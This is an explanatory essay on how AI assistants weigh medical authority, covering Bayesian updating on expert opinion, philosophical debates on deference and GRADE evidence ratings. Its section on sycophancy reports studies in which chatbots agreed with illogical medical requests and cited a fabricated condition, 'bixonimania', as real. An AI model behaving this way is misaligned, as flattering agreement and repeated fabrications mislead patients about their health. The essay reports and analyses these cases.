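# How AI assistants should weigh authority in medical answers

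## What authority means in medicine and how it reaches a model

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude now answer medical questions for a large part of the public. Each runs on a large language model, a program that produces text piece by piece from patterns in the writing its developers trained it on. The model usually has several sources to draw on. Suppose a healthy woman of 68 asks whether she should start taking a daily low-dose aspirin to prevent a first heart attack. Her doctor tells her to start, a public health agency advises people her age against starting, and a commentator with millions of followers recommends fish oil instead. A large trial found slightly fewer heart attacks among people on aspirin but slightly more serious bleeding, which doesn't settle whether she should take it. To answer her, the assistant has to decide, openly or by default, how much weight to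 give each source.

### Credentials, standing, reputation and evidence

An authority signal is anything about a source, apart from its evidence, that suggests people should believe it. In medicine the main ones are credentials, institutional standing and public reputation.

Credentials are degrees, licences and specialist certificates. They show that a person completed training and passed examinations, and a licence holder also answers to a board that can take the licence away. Credentials are useful evidence, because on most medical questions a doctor picked at random is more likely to be right than a stranger picked at random. But a licence covers a whole profession, so it doesn't show that this doctor has read anything about aspirin since qualifying, or that a surgeon has special knowledge of nutrition. Apart from his credentials, the woman's own doctor has her records. He may know of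 a scan showing that she is at unusually high risk, in which case his advice could be right for her while the agency's advice is right for most people of her age.

Institutional standing belongs to an organisation, such as a health agency, a teaching hospital or a journal. It mostly indicates that the organisation follows a procedure. An agency that issues advice on aspirin has usually had a committee study the question and published its reasons, and it can correct itself in public. Readers cannot tell from standing alone whether a particular statement went through that procedure, since a press officer's post and a two-year committee report carry the same logo. Agencies also face political pressure, rely on ageing reviews, and sometimes address a different question from the patient's, such as what is best for a whole population or a budget.

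Public reputation is fame, which can come from followers, prizes or television appearances. It shows that many people listen to someone, and sometimes that the person once did something well. A Nobel prize in chemistry is evidence of ability, but little evidence of knowledge about bleeding in older adults. Fame doesn't count against a claim either, because a famous commentator may be repeating a sound guideline. Still, of the kinds of authority, fame seems the weakest guide to whether a medical claim is true, and it may well produce the most text for a model to learn from.

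Evidence is what somebody measured, such as how many people took aspirin, how many had heart attacks, and how many bled. It bears directly on the claim and stays the same whoever cites it, but someone still has to judge how it applies to a particular person. A trial yields an average over its participants, who may have been younger or healthier than the person asking. The measurements can be wrong and, occasionally, fraudulent. No measurement can settle how much that person would mind a bleed compared with a heart attack. Most people cannot check a trial report, which is largely why they rely on authority. A model can process the report in seconds, but it cannot examine the patients or audit the data.

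### The main kinds of medical study

Randomised trials assign treatments by chance. Suppose 10,000 people join a trial, and a computer randomly assigns half to aspirin and half to an identical dummy pill (a placebo). After five years, the researchers count 100 heart attacks in the aspirin group and 120 in the placebo group, but 90 serious bleeds in the aspirin group and 60 in the placebo group. Because the groups were formed by chance, they should be alike on average in age, smoking, diet and even things nobody recorded, so aspirin is the most likely explanation for any difference too large to be luck. Per 1,000 people, these invented figures amount to four fewer heart attacks and six more bleeds with aspirin. Someone who favours aspirin could quote only the heart attack figures, which would be accurate but leave out the bleeds. Trials are also expensive, many last only a few years, and researchers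 often exclude people with several illnesses. Even in a big trial, researchers can miss a harm that affects one patient in 50,000.

In an observational study, researchers record what people do anyway and what happens to them afterwards. Aspirin users might have fewer heart attacks because they also see a doctor often and smoke less, or more because doctors gave aspirin to the patients they were most worried about. Researchers call this confounding, and statistical adjustment removes only the part due to factors they measured. But they can follow millions of people for decades this way, and for some questions there is no alternative, since nobody could ethically assign teenagers to smoke.

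In a systematic review, reviewers gather the studies on one question using a method they set in advance, including where they will search and which studies they will accept. They often combine the results into a single estimate, which is called meta-analysis. Setting the method in advance guards against picking whichever studies are convenient, but it cannot correct flaws in the studies themselves. A review can also go out of date as soon as a large new trial appears.

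A clinical guideline is a set of recommendations for care that a professional or public body issues, ideally based on a systematic review. Its authority comes from both the evidence and the standing of the institution that issues it. The panel starts from estimates of benefit and harm, often graded for certainty, and then judges how to weigh them, for example bleeding against heart attacks, and whether the treatment is worth its cost. Two panels can therefore read the same review correctly and still recommend different things. Knowing that "the guideline recommends it" is of limited use unless the reader also knows which evidence the panel had and what it was trying to achieve.

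### Four routes into an answer

A source can reach a model through training text, a user's statement, a pasted document or retrieval. The route matters because it affects how much information about the source's origin reaches the model.

Developers train a model by having it predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing and adjusting its internal numbers after each error. Sentences about aspirin from a journal, a hospital leaflet and a forum all adjust the same numbers. The model learns statistical associations without keeping a record of their sources, so it generally cannot look up which text lies behind a given answer. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is a chatbot your doctor?* lists medical journals and pages from Harvard Medical School or the Cleveland Clinic among the material that models can draw on, along with social media and question-and-answer forums. Nicholas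 Tiller, a researcher at the Lundquist Institute who tested five chatbots in February 2025, told the newspaper that for the most part they do not weigh information by the reliability of its source. That is one researcher's reading of models that developers have since replaced, so it is better treated as a hypothesis about current ones.

Some claims of authority come from the user, such as "I'm a nurse" or "my cardiologist told me to start". In the second case, the model receives the user's memory of what the cardiologist said, usually without the cardiologist's reasons. The user may also leave out important details. *5 things you should consider before asking an AI chatbot* (Perrone, 2026) describes an Oxford University study with 1,300 participants. Chatbots given complete written scenarios identified the underlying condition 95% of the time. But people who used the chatbots to research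 such conditions made no better decisions than people who searched online or trusted their own judgement, in part because they often left out information the chatbots needed. The study used chatbots from 2024, but newer models do not by themselves make people better at describing their situation.

A pasted document might be a laboratory report, a discharge letter or an article. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 US adults in February and March and found that 41% of those who had used AI for health in the past year had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctor's notes. Some products now connect directly to medical records. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health in January 2026 and said it can analyse medical records together with data from wellness apps and wearable devices, as Perrone reported. A document gives the model the exact wording,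 often with a letterhead and a signature. This is better than relying on the user's memory, but the letterhead also makes any error in the wording seem authoritative.

Retrieval means fetching documents and adding passages from them to the model's prompt, which is the whole text the model receives before it answers. Software turns the question into a search, and a ranking program selects the pages to draw from. The passages usually include the publisher's name and the date, which help the model weigh the source and let the user check it. However, the ranking program has already limited which sources the model can weigh, and it may have favoured popular pages over sound ones.

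In 2024, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, a team of researchers made up a condition called "bixonimania", in which too much screen time causes red, irritated eyes, and put fabricated studies about it on the internet. The papers named a university and a city that do not exist, and one line said that the entire paper was made up. Within weeks, chatbots were citing the condition as real when users described their symptoms. The speed suggests retrieval more than training, since developers do not usually retrain a model that fast, but the newspaper's account does not establish which it was. Either way, the form of a research paper seems to have outweighed its contents.

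However a claim of authority reaches the model, the model usually cannot verify who is speaking because it receives only text. Markers in the prompt separate the developer's instructions from the user's message, but anyone can type "I am a cardiologist" in that message. With a search tool, the model might confirm that a certain Dr Jones practises cardiology in Leeds, but not that Dr Jones is the person typing. However, a service for clinicians can check licences at sign-up and pass the result on to the model.

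People also have ordinary reasons to misdescribe themselves. Independent en Español's *¿Qué le preguntan los estadounidenses a la IA sobre su salud?* reported a poll in which 42% admitted lying about who their question concerned to protect their privacy, and 22% believed that AI takes its information only from reliable medical sources. The telehealth company MD Live, which has a commercial interest in the subject, commissioned the poll, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

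### Source deference, sycophancy and misplaced trust

Source deference is a change in a model's answer caused by attributing the same view to a different person in the prompt. For example, a user could ask, "Someone told me to start aspirin at 68. Is that right?" and then ask again with "a professor of cardiology" in place of "someone". If the answer reliably changes from no to yes, the professor's title caused the change.

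Sycophancy is agreeing with a claim because the user made it. The Philadelphia Inquirer cites researchers in *npj Digital Medicine* who found that models went along with illogical medical requests in up to 100% of cases, and who linked this agreeableness to a design that puts helpfulness first. Sycophancy is easy to confuse with source deference because both sway an answer for reasons other than evidence. They have opposite effects when the user doubts the source. If the woman writes, "My cardiologist wants me on aspirin, but I think that's a mistake," sycophancy favours her view and source deference favours the cardiologist's. If she writes, "I'm a cardiologist and I would start it," both favour the same answer, and a single exchange cannot show which is at work. Training a model to disagree with its users therefore does not necessarily train it to question authoritative sources.

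Deference is appropriate when the model's first answer was wrong and the cardiologist is right. Over-trust means following a source further than its reliability warrants, and under-trust means discounting a source that is more likely to be right than the model is. A tester can observe deference without knowing the correct answer, by changing the named source and checking whether the model's answer changes. To call the result over-trust or under-trust, the tester needs to know which answer is correct, or at least how often sources of that kind are right.

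In the aspirin case, a model that endorsed aspirin for everyone over 40 because a celebrated professor recommended it would be over-trusting. A model that repeated the agency's general advice after the woman had explained that her doctor prescribed aspirin because of a heart scan might well be under-trusting. The same model could make both errors, deferring to the professor's title and dismissing a nurse who has just read the patient's chart. An instruction to ignore all credentials would stop the model from deferring to the professor, but would make it more likely to discount the woman's doctor.

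### How many people ask, and how many act alone

The most recent detailed figures come from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 and found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all adults use them to figure out what is causing symptoms, 22% to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Use falls with age, from 44% of adults under 30 to 17% of those 65 and over.

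Other surveys found similar rates, and the differences partly reflect what the pollsters asked. In the poll from February and March, KFF found that 32% had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. In a later KFF poll (2026) of 2,480 adults in May, 29% did so at least once a month, up from 17% in June 2024. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports the biggest increases among first-time users and adults 45 and older. In Hungary, Origo's *Kiderült* (2026) reports a survey by the insurer NN in which 46% of internet users aged 18 to 69 had asked AI a health question. Clinicians remain a far more common source than chatbots. In an October 2025 Pew survey reported by PBS, about 85% of US adults said they get health information from health care providers at least sometimes, compared with about 20% from chatbots.

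Fewer surveys measure what people do with the answers. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, by Raynes and Maese, reports a Gallup survey of more than 5,500 US adults from late 2025. Among those who had used AI for health in the previous 30 days, 14% had skipped a visit because of what it told them. The survey question, reproduced in West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*, is fairly strict because it covers only a provider "you otherwise would have seen". Raynes and Maese project the result to 14 million adults, which is hard to reconcile with the 66 million who have ever used AI for health according to West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026). Recent users cannot outnumber everyone who has ever used it, and 14% of 66 million is only about 9 million, so the percentage is safer to rely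 on than the projection.

Many more people receive an answer and never take it to a clinician. KFF found that 58% of those who had used AI for physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider, while 42% of those who had used it for mental health followed up with a mental health professional. Skipping the follow-up isn't necessarily harmful, since many questions about colds and vitamins don't need a doctor. The share acting alone was higher in the MD Live poll in Independent en Español, where 63% of AI users said they had followed its health advice without first confirming it with a professional. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025), which used an earlier and much smaller sample, found that 30 of 63 chatbot users had followed the advice and 12 had cross-checked it. Both rates were lower than for search engines or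 health websites, which suggests that people at the time took chatbots less seriously than those sources.

People can act on an answer without fully trusting it. Only 4% of the recent users in the survey by Raynes and Maese strongly trusted the accuracy of AI health information. In the May KFF poll, 44% of adults were not confident that they could tell whether health information from a chatbot was true. Some people have few alternatives. Among users aged 18 to 29 in the earlier KFF poll, 38% said a major reason they turned to AI was that they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. About one in five of all adults in that age group had asked AI about their physical health in the past year and then not followed up with a doctor, roughly twice the share among older adults.

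## How far a source's word should move an answer

To say that a model trusted a source too much or too little, a tester needs some idea of how far the source's word ought to have moved it. Probability theory offers a benchmark. Take the model's belief in each possible answer before the source speaks, and multiply it by the chance that the source would say what it said if that answer were true. Then rescale the products so that they add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule, which in short form reads:

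*new belief in an option ∝ old belief in it × chance that the source would say this if the option were true*

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Nobody programs a language model to do this multiplication, but a tester can do it by hand and compare the result with the model's answer.

### A worked example

Suppose a user describes a sore, swollen calf that has four possible causes, which are a pulled muscle, a blood clot in a deep vein, a burst cyst behind the knee and a skin infection. From the description, the model assigns a probability of 0.70 to a pulled muscle and 0.10 to each of the others. The user then mentions that a physician thinks it is a clot. Assume that physicians get such cases right 75% of the time and that their errors are split evenly among the three wrong answers. If the cause is a clot, the chance that the physician says so is 0.75. If it is something else, the chance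 that the physician says "clot" is a third of the remaining 0.25, or about 0.083.

| Option | Old belief | Chance of hearing "clot" if this option is true | Product | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, pulled muscle | 0.70 | 0.083 | 0.058 | 0.39 |
| B, clot | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.075 | 0.50 |
| C, burst cyst | 0.10 | 0.083 | 0.008 | 0.06 |
| D, skin infection | 0.10 | 0.083 | 0.008 | 0.06 |

The products add up to 0.15, and dividing each by 0.15 gives the last column (with some rounding). B has risen to 0.50 and A has fallen to 0.39, so the model should change its answer from A to B. The physician is nine times as likely to say "clot" when the cause is a clot as when it is a pulled muscle. Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio, and it measures how strongly his word favors a clot over a pulled muscle. The model began seven times as confident in the muscle as in the clot, so a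 factor of nine is just enough to make the clot more likely.

A medical student who is right 40% of the time has a 0.40 chance of saying "clot" if it is one and a 0.20 chance if it is not. That ratio of two raises B only to 0.18 and leaves A ahead at 0.64. The physician's word would not change the answer either if the model had begun at 0.95 for A, with the other 0.05 split evenly among the other three answers. The model would then have been 57 times as confident in the muscle as in the clot, and his word would raise B only to 0.13. When the source's errors and the model's remaining probability are each spread evenly over the other answers, as they are here, the leading answer changes exactly when the source's accuracy exceeds the model's initial confidence in that answer.

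So it is sometimes rational for a model to change its answer because of what a physician says, and a model that never did would give physicians too little weight. But even rational changes often go wrong. Over many cases like the one in the table, switching to the clot replaces a wrong answer with the right one (a useful correction) 50% of the time, the right answer with a wrong one (a harmful flip) 39% of the time, and one wrong answer with another 11% of the time. We therefore can't conclude from a count of harmful flips alone that a model gives physicians too much weight.

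The arithmetic is easy, but its inputs are hard to estimate. Errors are rarely spread evenly across the wrong answers, because some are more tempting than others. If physicians mistake 20% of pulled muscles for clots, a diagnosis of "clot" is much less informative, and in the same example B reaches only 0.32 while A stays ahead at 0.60. The 75% figure also has to hold for cases like this one, and a physician's career record includes many easy cases that nobody would bring to a chatbot. Finally, the model has to be right in about 70% of the cases where it reports a confidence of 0.70.

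### Sources that may be dishonest

Now suppose the physician may be insincere as well as fallible, with a 20% chance that he would say "clot" whatever the truth, perhaps because he owns the clinic that sells the scans. If the cause is a clot, the chance that he says "clot" is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2, or 0.80. If it is something else, the chance is 0.8 × 0.083 + 0.2, or about 0.27. The likelihood ratio drops from nine to three, so the probability of a clot reaches only 0.25, and a pulled muscle remains the most likely cause at 0.58. Even this fairly modest suspicion removes most of the value of his expertise. If the model were sure that he would say "clot" regardless, his training would make no difference.

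The same calculation shows that hearing "clot", an unlikely diagnosis to begin with, raises the chance that he is speaking from interest from 0.20 to about 0.63. If he had said "pulled muscle", which earns him nothing, he could only have been speaking honestly, and his word would have kept its full factor of nine. In this case, the calculation supports the extra credit people often give to someone who speaks against his own interest.

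The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) makes a related point about sincere bias in *Experts*, citing a study of analyses of new cancer drugs. Of the analyses with nonprofit funding, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug company funding. This gap could arise without anyone lying. Companies may also choose to fund analyses of the drugs they expect to do well, so the gap probably isn't all bias. Still, if 95% of company-funded analyses avoid an unfavourable conclusion, one more is weak evidence in a drug's favour, while an unfavourable one deserves attention.

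A user who invents or misremembers a physician's endorsement creates the same problem for an AI assistant as a dishonest physician does. If there is a 20% chance that the user would report "clot" whatever the physician said, the probabilities are the same as they were for the clinic owner.

### Sources that copy one another

Suppose a second physician, just as accurate, also says "clot". If she examined the leg herself without knowing her colleague's opinion, her answer multiplies the odds by nine again, and the probability of a clot rises from 0.50 to 0.90. If she read her colleague's note and repeated it, she would have said "clot" whether or not there was one, so the probability should stay at 0.50. If she repeats the note half the time and judges for herself the other half, the probability rises to about 0.62.

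Goldman's general rule is that a further source adds weight only if it is more likely to agree with the earlier source when that source is right than when it is wrong. He calls a source that fails this test a non-discriminating reflector. The obvious example is a guru's disciple who believes whatever the guru believes. A follower who agrees with the guru only 40% of the time also adds no weight if that rate is the same whether the guru is right or wrong.

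Health agencies often rely on the same review. Suppose five of them advise against starting aspirin at 68 and all five cite one systematic review. If the review had been wrong, most of them would probably have given the same advice, so together they count as little more than one agency. How much more depends on what their staff did with the review. Goldman allows that someone who hears another person's reasons, looks for objections and finds answers to them has added something, even without collecting new data. An agency that rechecked the trials therefore adds more than one that put a summary on its website, because rechecking gave it a chance to catch a mistake. For the same reason, two research groups with separate data can outweigh ten organisations that repeat a third group's conclusion.

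Coady disputes Goldman's rule in *When experts disagree*, arguing that it is not true in general and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. Copying could still be informative if, for example, the source chose what to copy. An agency that considered six reviews and adopted one has given its readers some evidence about that review, even if it repeated every word. But that evidence comes from the agency's judgement in choosing, so a reader would need some reason to think that the agency actually chose.

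The model's 0.70 may also already reflect the review that an agency cites. If so, the agency's statement partly repeats evidence the model has already used, and it should move the answer very little. The model cannot correct for this precisely because it has no record of which texts shaped its beliefs. It can at least check whether a source offers new information, such as an examination or a recent trial, or restates what is already widely published.

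### What to believe and what to advise

A clot in a deep vein can travel to the lungs and kill, while a pulled muscle heals. That danger matters when someone decides what to do about a swollen calf, but it should not raise their estimate of how likely a clot is. Bayes' rule has no term for danger, and the danger of clots does not make them more common in swollen calves.

After the student's opinion, the model's estimated probability is 0.18 for a clot and 0.64 for a pulled muscle. Suppose missing a clot is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary ultrasound scan. A scan is then worthwhile whenever the probability of a clot is above about 0.02, so the model should say that a pulled muscle is the most likely cause but still advise a prompt scan. The probability of a clot was already 0.10 before anyone offered an opinion, so the student's opinion raises the estimate without changing the advice.

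Other actions need more certainty. Even at a probability of 0.50, after the physician has spoken, it would be rash to take blood thinners for three months without a scan, because these drugs can cause serious bleeding and the scan could settle the question.

A model that exaggerated the probability of a clot to get a user to a clinic might help her that day, but it would also misinform her. If a physician then told her it was a pulled muscle, she would be harder to reassure because the model had given her an inflated probability.

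### Does an expert's judgement replace one's own?

The benchmark treats an expert's word as one piece of evidence among others. Several philosophers think this gives a layperson's own reasoning too large a role.

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, starts from how much people believe without holding the evidence for it, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. In his view, a layperson can have good reason to believe a claim because she has good reason to think that an expert has good reasons for it. Her reasons are about the expert. They do not strengthen the case for the claim, because the evidence was just as strong before she found out that the expert had it. (Under Bayes' rule an expert's statement does count as evidence, and Hardwig concedes that the dispute depends on how one defines the word.)

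Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for oneself. A layperson may raise an objection, but only the expert is competent to judge it, and the layperson may have to accept that it is a bad objection even though it still seems good to her. He says a patient who hears conflicting medical opinions should not make his own diagnosis, even after reading up a little. The main exceptions to deferring are cases where the expert may be lying, have an interest in the outcome, or be covering for colleagues. If even the best experts disagree, the layperson has to suspend belief or admit that her choice has no rational basis.

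This seems too pessimistic about what laypeople can find out. Goldman objects that people who lack an expert's reasons may still have grounds to think one expert's reasons are better than another's. He lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments each expert gives, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), interests and biases, and past track records. A listener who cannot judge a technical claim may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other does not. Goldman warns that speed and polish are much weaker signs, since coached witnesses have them too. They are weaker still in a chatbot, which can be fluent about almost anything.

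Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of all. A layperson can judge some of an expert's earlier answers, because some claims that only an expert can assess at first become easy for anyone to check later. Few people can work out now whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will see whether there is one. Similarly, a patient can often see that a treatment has worked. Track records help less with preventive medicine. Nobody can identify a heart attack that aspirin prevented, so a doctor could give bad advice about aspirin for 30 years without any single patient being able to notice.

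Linda Zagzebski, a philosopher who defends belief on authority, goes further than Hardwig. Under the pre-emption thesis in her *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), the fact that an authority believes something is a reason to believe it that replaces one's other reasons and is "not simply added to them". A person may treat someone as an authority in this way if she conscientiously judges that believing what the authority believes is more likely to lead her to the truth, or to a belief that will survive her own later reflection, than working it out herself. In her book *Epistemic Authority*, Zagzebski adds that the reason does not depend on what the authority believes, so if the authority had believed the opposite, that would have been a reason to believe the opposite. Under Bayes' rule, by contrast, an unlikely claim from the same source ends up less credible than a likely one.

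The main argument for replacement comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Lackey (2018) calls it the Track Record Argument in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*. Suppose I am wrong more often than some authority, and I give its view extra weight without always following it. I then make mistakes as rarely as the authority does where I end up agreeing with it, but at my own higher rate where I still disagree, so I would do best to follow it every time. Zagzebski supports this with experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time. Rats always bet on green and are right 75% of the time. People bet on green about 75% of the time, which works out to being right only about 63% of the time.

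Raz's argument assumes that no other relevant information is available, but a model often has some, because it is more confident about some questions than others. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and a physician 75%, so that deferring every time would yield 75%. Suppose also that the model's 70% is an average over two equal groups of questions, with 95% accuracy on the first and 45% on the second, and that its confidence shows which group a question belongs to. If the physician is right 75% of the time on both groups, the model can keep its own answers on the first, defer on the second, and be right 85% of the time. If the model's confidence is uninformative, this gain disappears and Raz's argument holds.

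Lackey reaches a similar conclusion without the numbers. She argues that following an authority except when one knows it is wrong would be better than always following it, and that applying the exception requires the reasons that pre-emption sets aside. She adds that even always following the authority doesn't require replacing one's own reasons with its word, since one could weigh its word and find each time that it outweighs everything else.

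Lackey's best-known criticism concerns a case that Zagzebski herself raises, in which a physician tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of her life. Zagzebski answers that the patient trusts her belief that this is too many pills more than her belief that the physician is an authority, so he stops being one. Lackey replies that the patient is then just weighing the physician's word against her own beliefs. If she had really set aside everything else she knew about pills, she would have no reason to find 4,000 an hour absurd. Pre-emption also has trouble when two authorities contradict each other, since neither can replace the patient's reasons without also replacing the other's view. Lackey thinks we should treat every expert as an adviser, much as jurors do when they hear expert witnesses from both sides.

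Later papers have taken up both positions. *Expertise and Authority* (2019) defends an account of authority that is meant to avoid Lackey's criticisms. *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* adds the objection that some experts prey on those who trust them, and someone who has put her other reasons aside has little left to help her notice. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) argues that pre-emption goes wrong when the person and the authority already agree, or when their beliefs come in degrees. The calf example helps show why. If the model holds "pulled muscle" at 0.95 and the physician agrees, Bayes' rule raises the figure to 0.99. If the physician's word simply replaced the model's reasons, the figure would fall to 0.75, so the physician's agreement would make the model less confident.

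Weighing an expert's word alongside one's own reasons seems a better general account than replacing those reasons with it. Weighing can also explain why replacement is so often nearly right, because when an expert knows much more than the listener, the listener's own reasons make almost no difference to the result. *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* argues that people should adopt neither adding the expert's word to their own reasons nor replacing those reasons as a general policy.

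### Critical questions and Bayesian networks

A listener who decides to weigh an expert's word still needs to know what to ask about it. The argumentation theorist Douglas Walton treats an appeal to an expert as an argument that people may accept provisionally. Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, pairs it with a set of critical questions, of which there are six in his standard list:

- How credible is the source as an expert?
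- Is it an expert in the relevant field?
- What exactly did it say?
- Is it personally reliable?
- Do other experts agree?
- Does the statement rest on evidence?

If someone asks one of these questions, the argument loses its force until there is a satisfactory answer.

Each question corresponds to part of the probability calculation. Expertise and field determine the accuracy figure, so a surgeon who is right 75% of the time about hernias might be assigned 45% for diet. Personal reliability is the chance that the source would have said something else if the truth had been different. Agreement adds more likelihood ratios, which are smaller when experts copy one another. Asking exactly what the expert said guards against turning "we should rule out a clot" into "it is a clot", an easy mistake when the model has only the patient's recollection. Asking about evidence helps show whether the source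 adds anything the model hasn't already counted. Answers are usually only partly reassuring, and the model then needs the calculation to work out how far to move, because the questions alone don't determine it.

Harris, Hahn and colleagues (2016), in *The appeal to expert opinion*, turn this kind of scheme into a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities joined by arrows, with a probability table for each quantity. Their network treats expertise and trustworthiness separately, so doubting one doesn't require doubting the other. The clinic owner example did the same on a smaller scale, with 75% for his expertise and 80% for his honesty. In two experiments, the researchers asked people to rate how convincing they found a claim that an expert supported, and the ratings were broadly consistent with the network's predictions. This suggests that people combine expertise and trust in roughly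 the right way, but it doesn't show that they can tell how expert or honest a real source is.

Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, is much more sceptical. He argues that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices, so nobody has justified the assumption that their judgements count as evidence. In the terms used here, he doubts that expert likelihood ratios are much above one. Researchers can measure these ratios for each field and type of question, and the results could well differ between reading X-rays and predicting how long a patient will live.

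### A reader who cannot examine the patient

These philosophers were writing about people. A language model is neither a typical layperson nor a typical expert, so some parts of their arguments may not apply to it.

Hardwig describes a layperson who has not done the research, could not do it, cannot assess it and may not even understand it. A current model has not run a trial or listened to a heart, and could not do so on its own. But it can explain most trial reports and find many of their weaknesses, so its inability to assess or understand the research is only partial. It therefore resembles what Goldman calls an expert in the weak sense, someone who knows the evidence in a field and what prominent people think of it. He points out that such a person can still be largely wrong about the field's main questions. The model's wide reading is a reason to take its 0.70 seriously, but only its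 record on questions with known answers can show whether the figure is accurate.

Lackey's view fits the model well on general questions, such as whether aspirin prevents more heart attacks than it causes serious bleeds in healthy people of 68. An agency's reasons are usually public, so the model can compare them with the trials instead of relying on the agency's name. The model still depends on other people's honesty. Hardwig observes that most footnotes are appeals to authority, and describes a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it.

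Questions about a particular patient are different. If a physician reports that a patient's calf is hot and four centimetres thicker than the other one, the model has no observation of its own to weigh against the report, so the result comes close to Zagzebski's replacement. Weighing and replacing would give the same answer if the physician had all the model's relevant information and more, and reasoned well from it, because his judgement would already include the model's reasons and adding them again would count them twice. Usually each has information the other lacks, since the physician has felt the leg and the model may have information from a trial he hasn't read. So it makes sense for the model to accept his observation almost as given, weigh his diagnosis, and treat his choice of treatment as a judgement that also depends on the stakes and on what the patient wants.

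Lackey imagines an oncologist who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. She has not seen the test results and is relying entirely on a competent colleague's word. She knows the diagnosis is correct, but she cannot answer the patient's questions about it, and Lackey thinks an expert in that position should not simply assert it. An assistant is in much the same position when it repeats an agency's advice but cannot say what the advice is based on.

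A doctor's advice can also be evidence of facts the assistant hasn't been told. Suppose that 5% of women aged 68 have a scan result that would justify aspirin, and that doctors recommend it to 90% of those women and to 10% of the others. With these invented figures, learning that a woman's doctor recommended aspirin raises the chance that she has such a result from 5% to about 32%. The doctor may well have been following an old habit, but 32% is high enough that the assistant should ask her whether the doctor mentioned a scan before telling her that the general advice is against starting aspirin.

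## Judging a medical source step by step

The probability calculation requires an estimate of how reliable a source is on the question at hand. An assistant can make a rough estimate by running a set of checks in a fixed order. The order matters because the most visible signals, such as a famous name or a logo, tend to be less informative than the evidence.

1. State the exact claim.
2. Decide whether it is a finding, a recommendation or a policy.
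3. Find the evidence under it.
4. Grade that evidence.
5. Check the date, any retraction, conflicts of interest, and whether sources that agree are independent.
6. Check that the speaker's credentials fit the field.
7. Use reputation last, and only if the question is still open.

Few questions need all seven checks. For a question about a cold, a current guideline from an organization that publishes its methods is usually enough. All seven are worth doing when sources disagree, when a claim is surprising, or when acting on a wrong answer could do serious harm.

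### From the claim to its evidence

"Aspirin is good for your heart" is too vague to check. An exact claim names the people, the treatment, the alternative, the outcome and the period, for example that healthy 68-year-olds who take low-dose aspirin daily have fewer heart attacks over five years than those who take a placebo. Writing out the claim this way sometimes shows that two sources don't actually disagree. A cardiologist who recommends aspirin after a heart attack doesn't contradict an agency that advises healthy people against starting it, because their advice is for different people.

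"Aspirin prevented four heart attacks per 1,000 people" is a finding, which is either right or wrong. "Healthy people of 68 should not start aspirin" is a recommendation, which also depends on how much people mind a bleed compared with a heart attack. "This health plan does not pay for aspirin" is a policy, and the reason may be cost, law or administrative convenience. An insurer's refusal to pay for a drug is poor evidence that the drug doesn't work, but a user may well present it that way.

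The assistant can then trace the claim back, from a news article to the guideline it mentions, and from the guideline to a systematic review. If the review is old or there isn't one, the assistant has to look at the trials. At each stage it should check that the cited document supports the claim for the same kind of patients and the same outcome. Reading the "bixonimania" papers this closely would have exposed them as fabricated. Sometimes a claim rests only on a doctor's experience. That is weak evidence, though for a rare disease it may be all anyone has, and the assistant should tell the user so.

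### How GRADE rates certainty

Many guideline panels grade evidence with a system called GRADE, short for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation. So does Cochrane, an international non-profit organisation that produces systematic reviews. GRADE rates the certainty of evidence, which means how confident one can be that a measured effect is close to the true one. It has four levels:

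- High: further research is very unlikely to change our confidence in the estimate.
- Moderate: further research is likely to matter and may change the estimate.
- Low: further research is very likely to matter and will probably change the estimate.
- Very low: any estimate is very uncertain.

*Heart Failure Management in 2023*, which compares the rating systems in several heart failure guidelines, defines the top two ratings in nearly these terms. Reviewers rate the evidence for each outcome separately, so the evidence on aspirin could be rated high for heart attacks and low for dementia.

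The starting point depends on the kind of study. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies starts lower, normally at low, as *Impact of clinical decision support systems (cdss) on clinical outcomes* (2025) sets out in its plan for a review. Reviewers then lower the rating if they find serious problems of five kinds:

- Risk of bias: flaws in how researchers ran the studies, such as many participants dropping out.
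- Inconsistency: the studies disagree and nobody can explain why.
- Indirectness: the studies covered different people, treatments or outcomes from those in the question, such as men of 50 when the user is a woman of 68.
- Imprecision: there were so few heart attacks or bleeds that the true effect could be large or nothing.
- Publication bias: researchers or sponsors probably left unwelcome results unpublished.

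Reviewers usually lower the rating by one level for a serious problem and by two for a very serious one. They can also raise it, mainly for observational studies, if the effect is very large, if higher doses go with bigger effects, or if the likely confounding would have hidden the effect instead of creating it. The link between smoking and lung cancer meets the first two conditions, which helps explain why people can be sure of it without a trial.

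A rating describes how certain the evidence is, not how large the benefit is. If the invented aspirin trial were flawless, we would be highly certain of a small benefit of four fewer heart attacks per 1,000 people. A treatment with a low rating may still work.

### Strong advice on weak evidence

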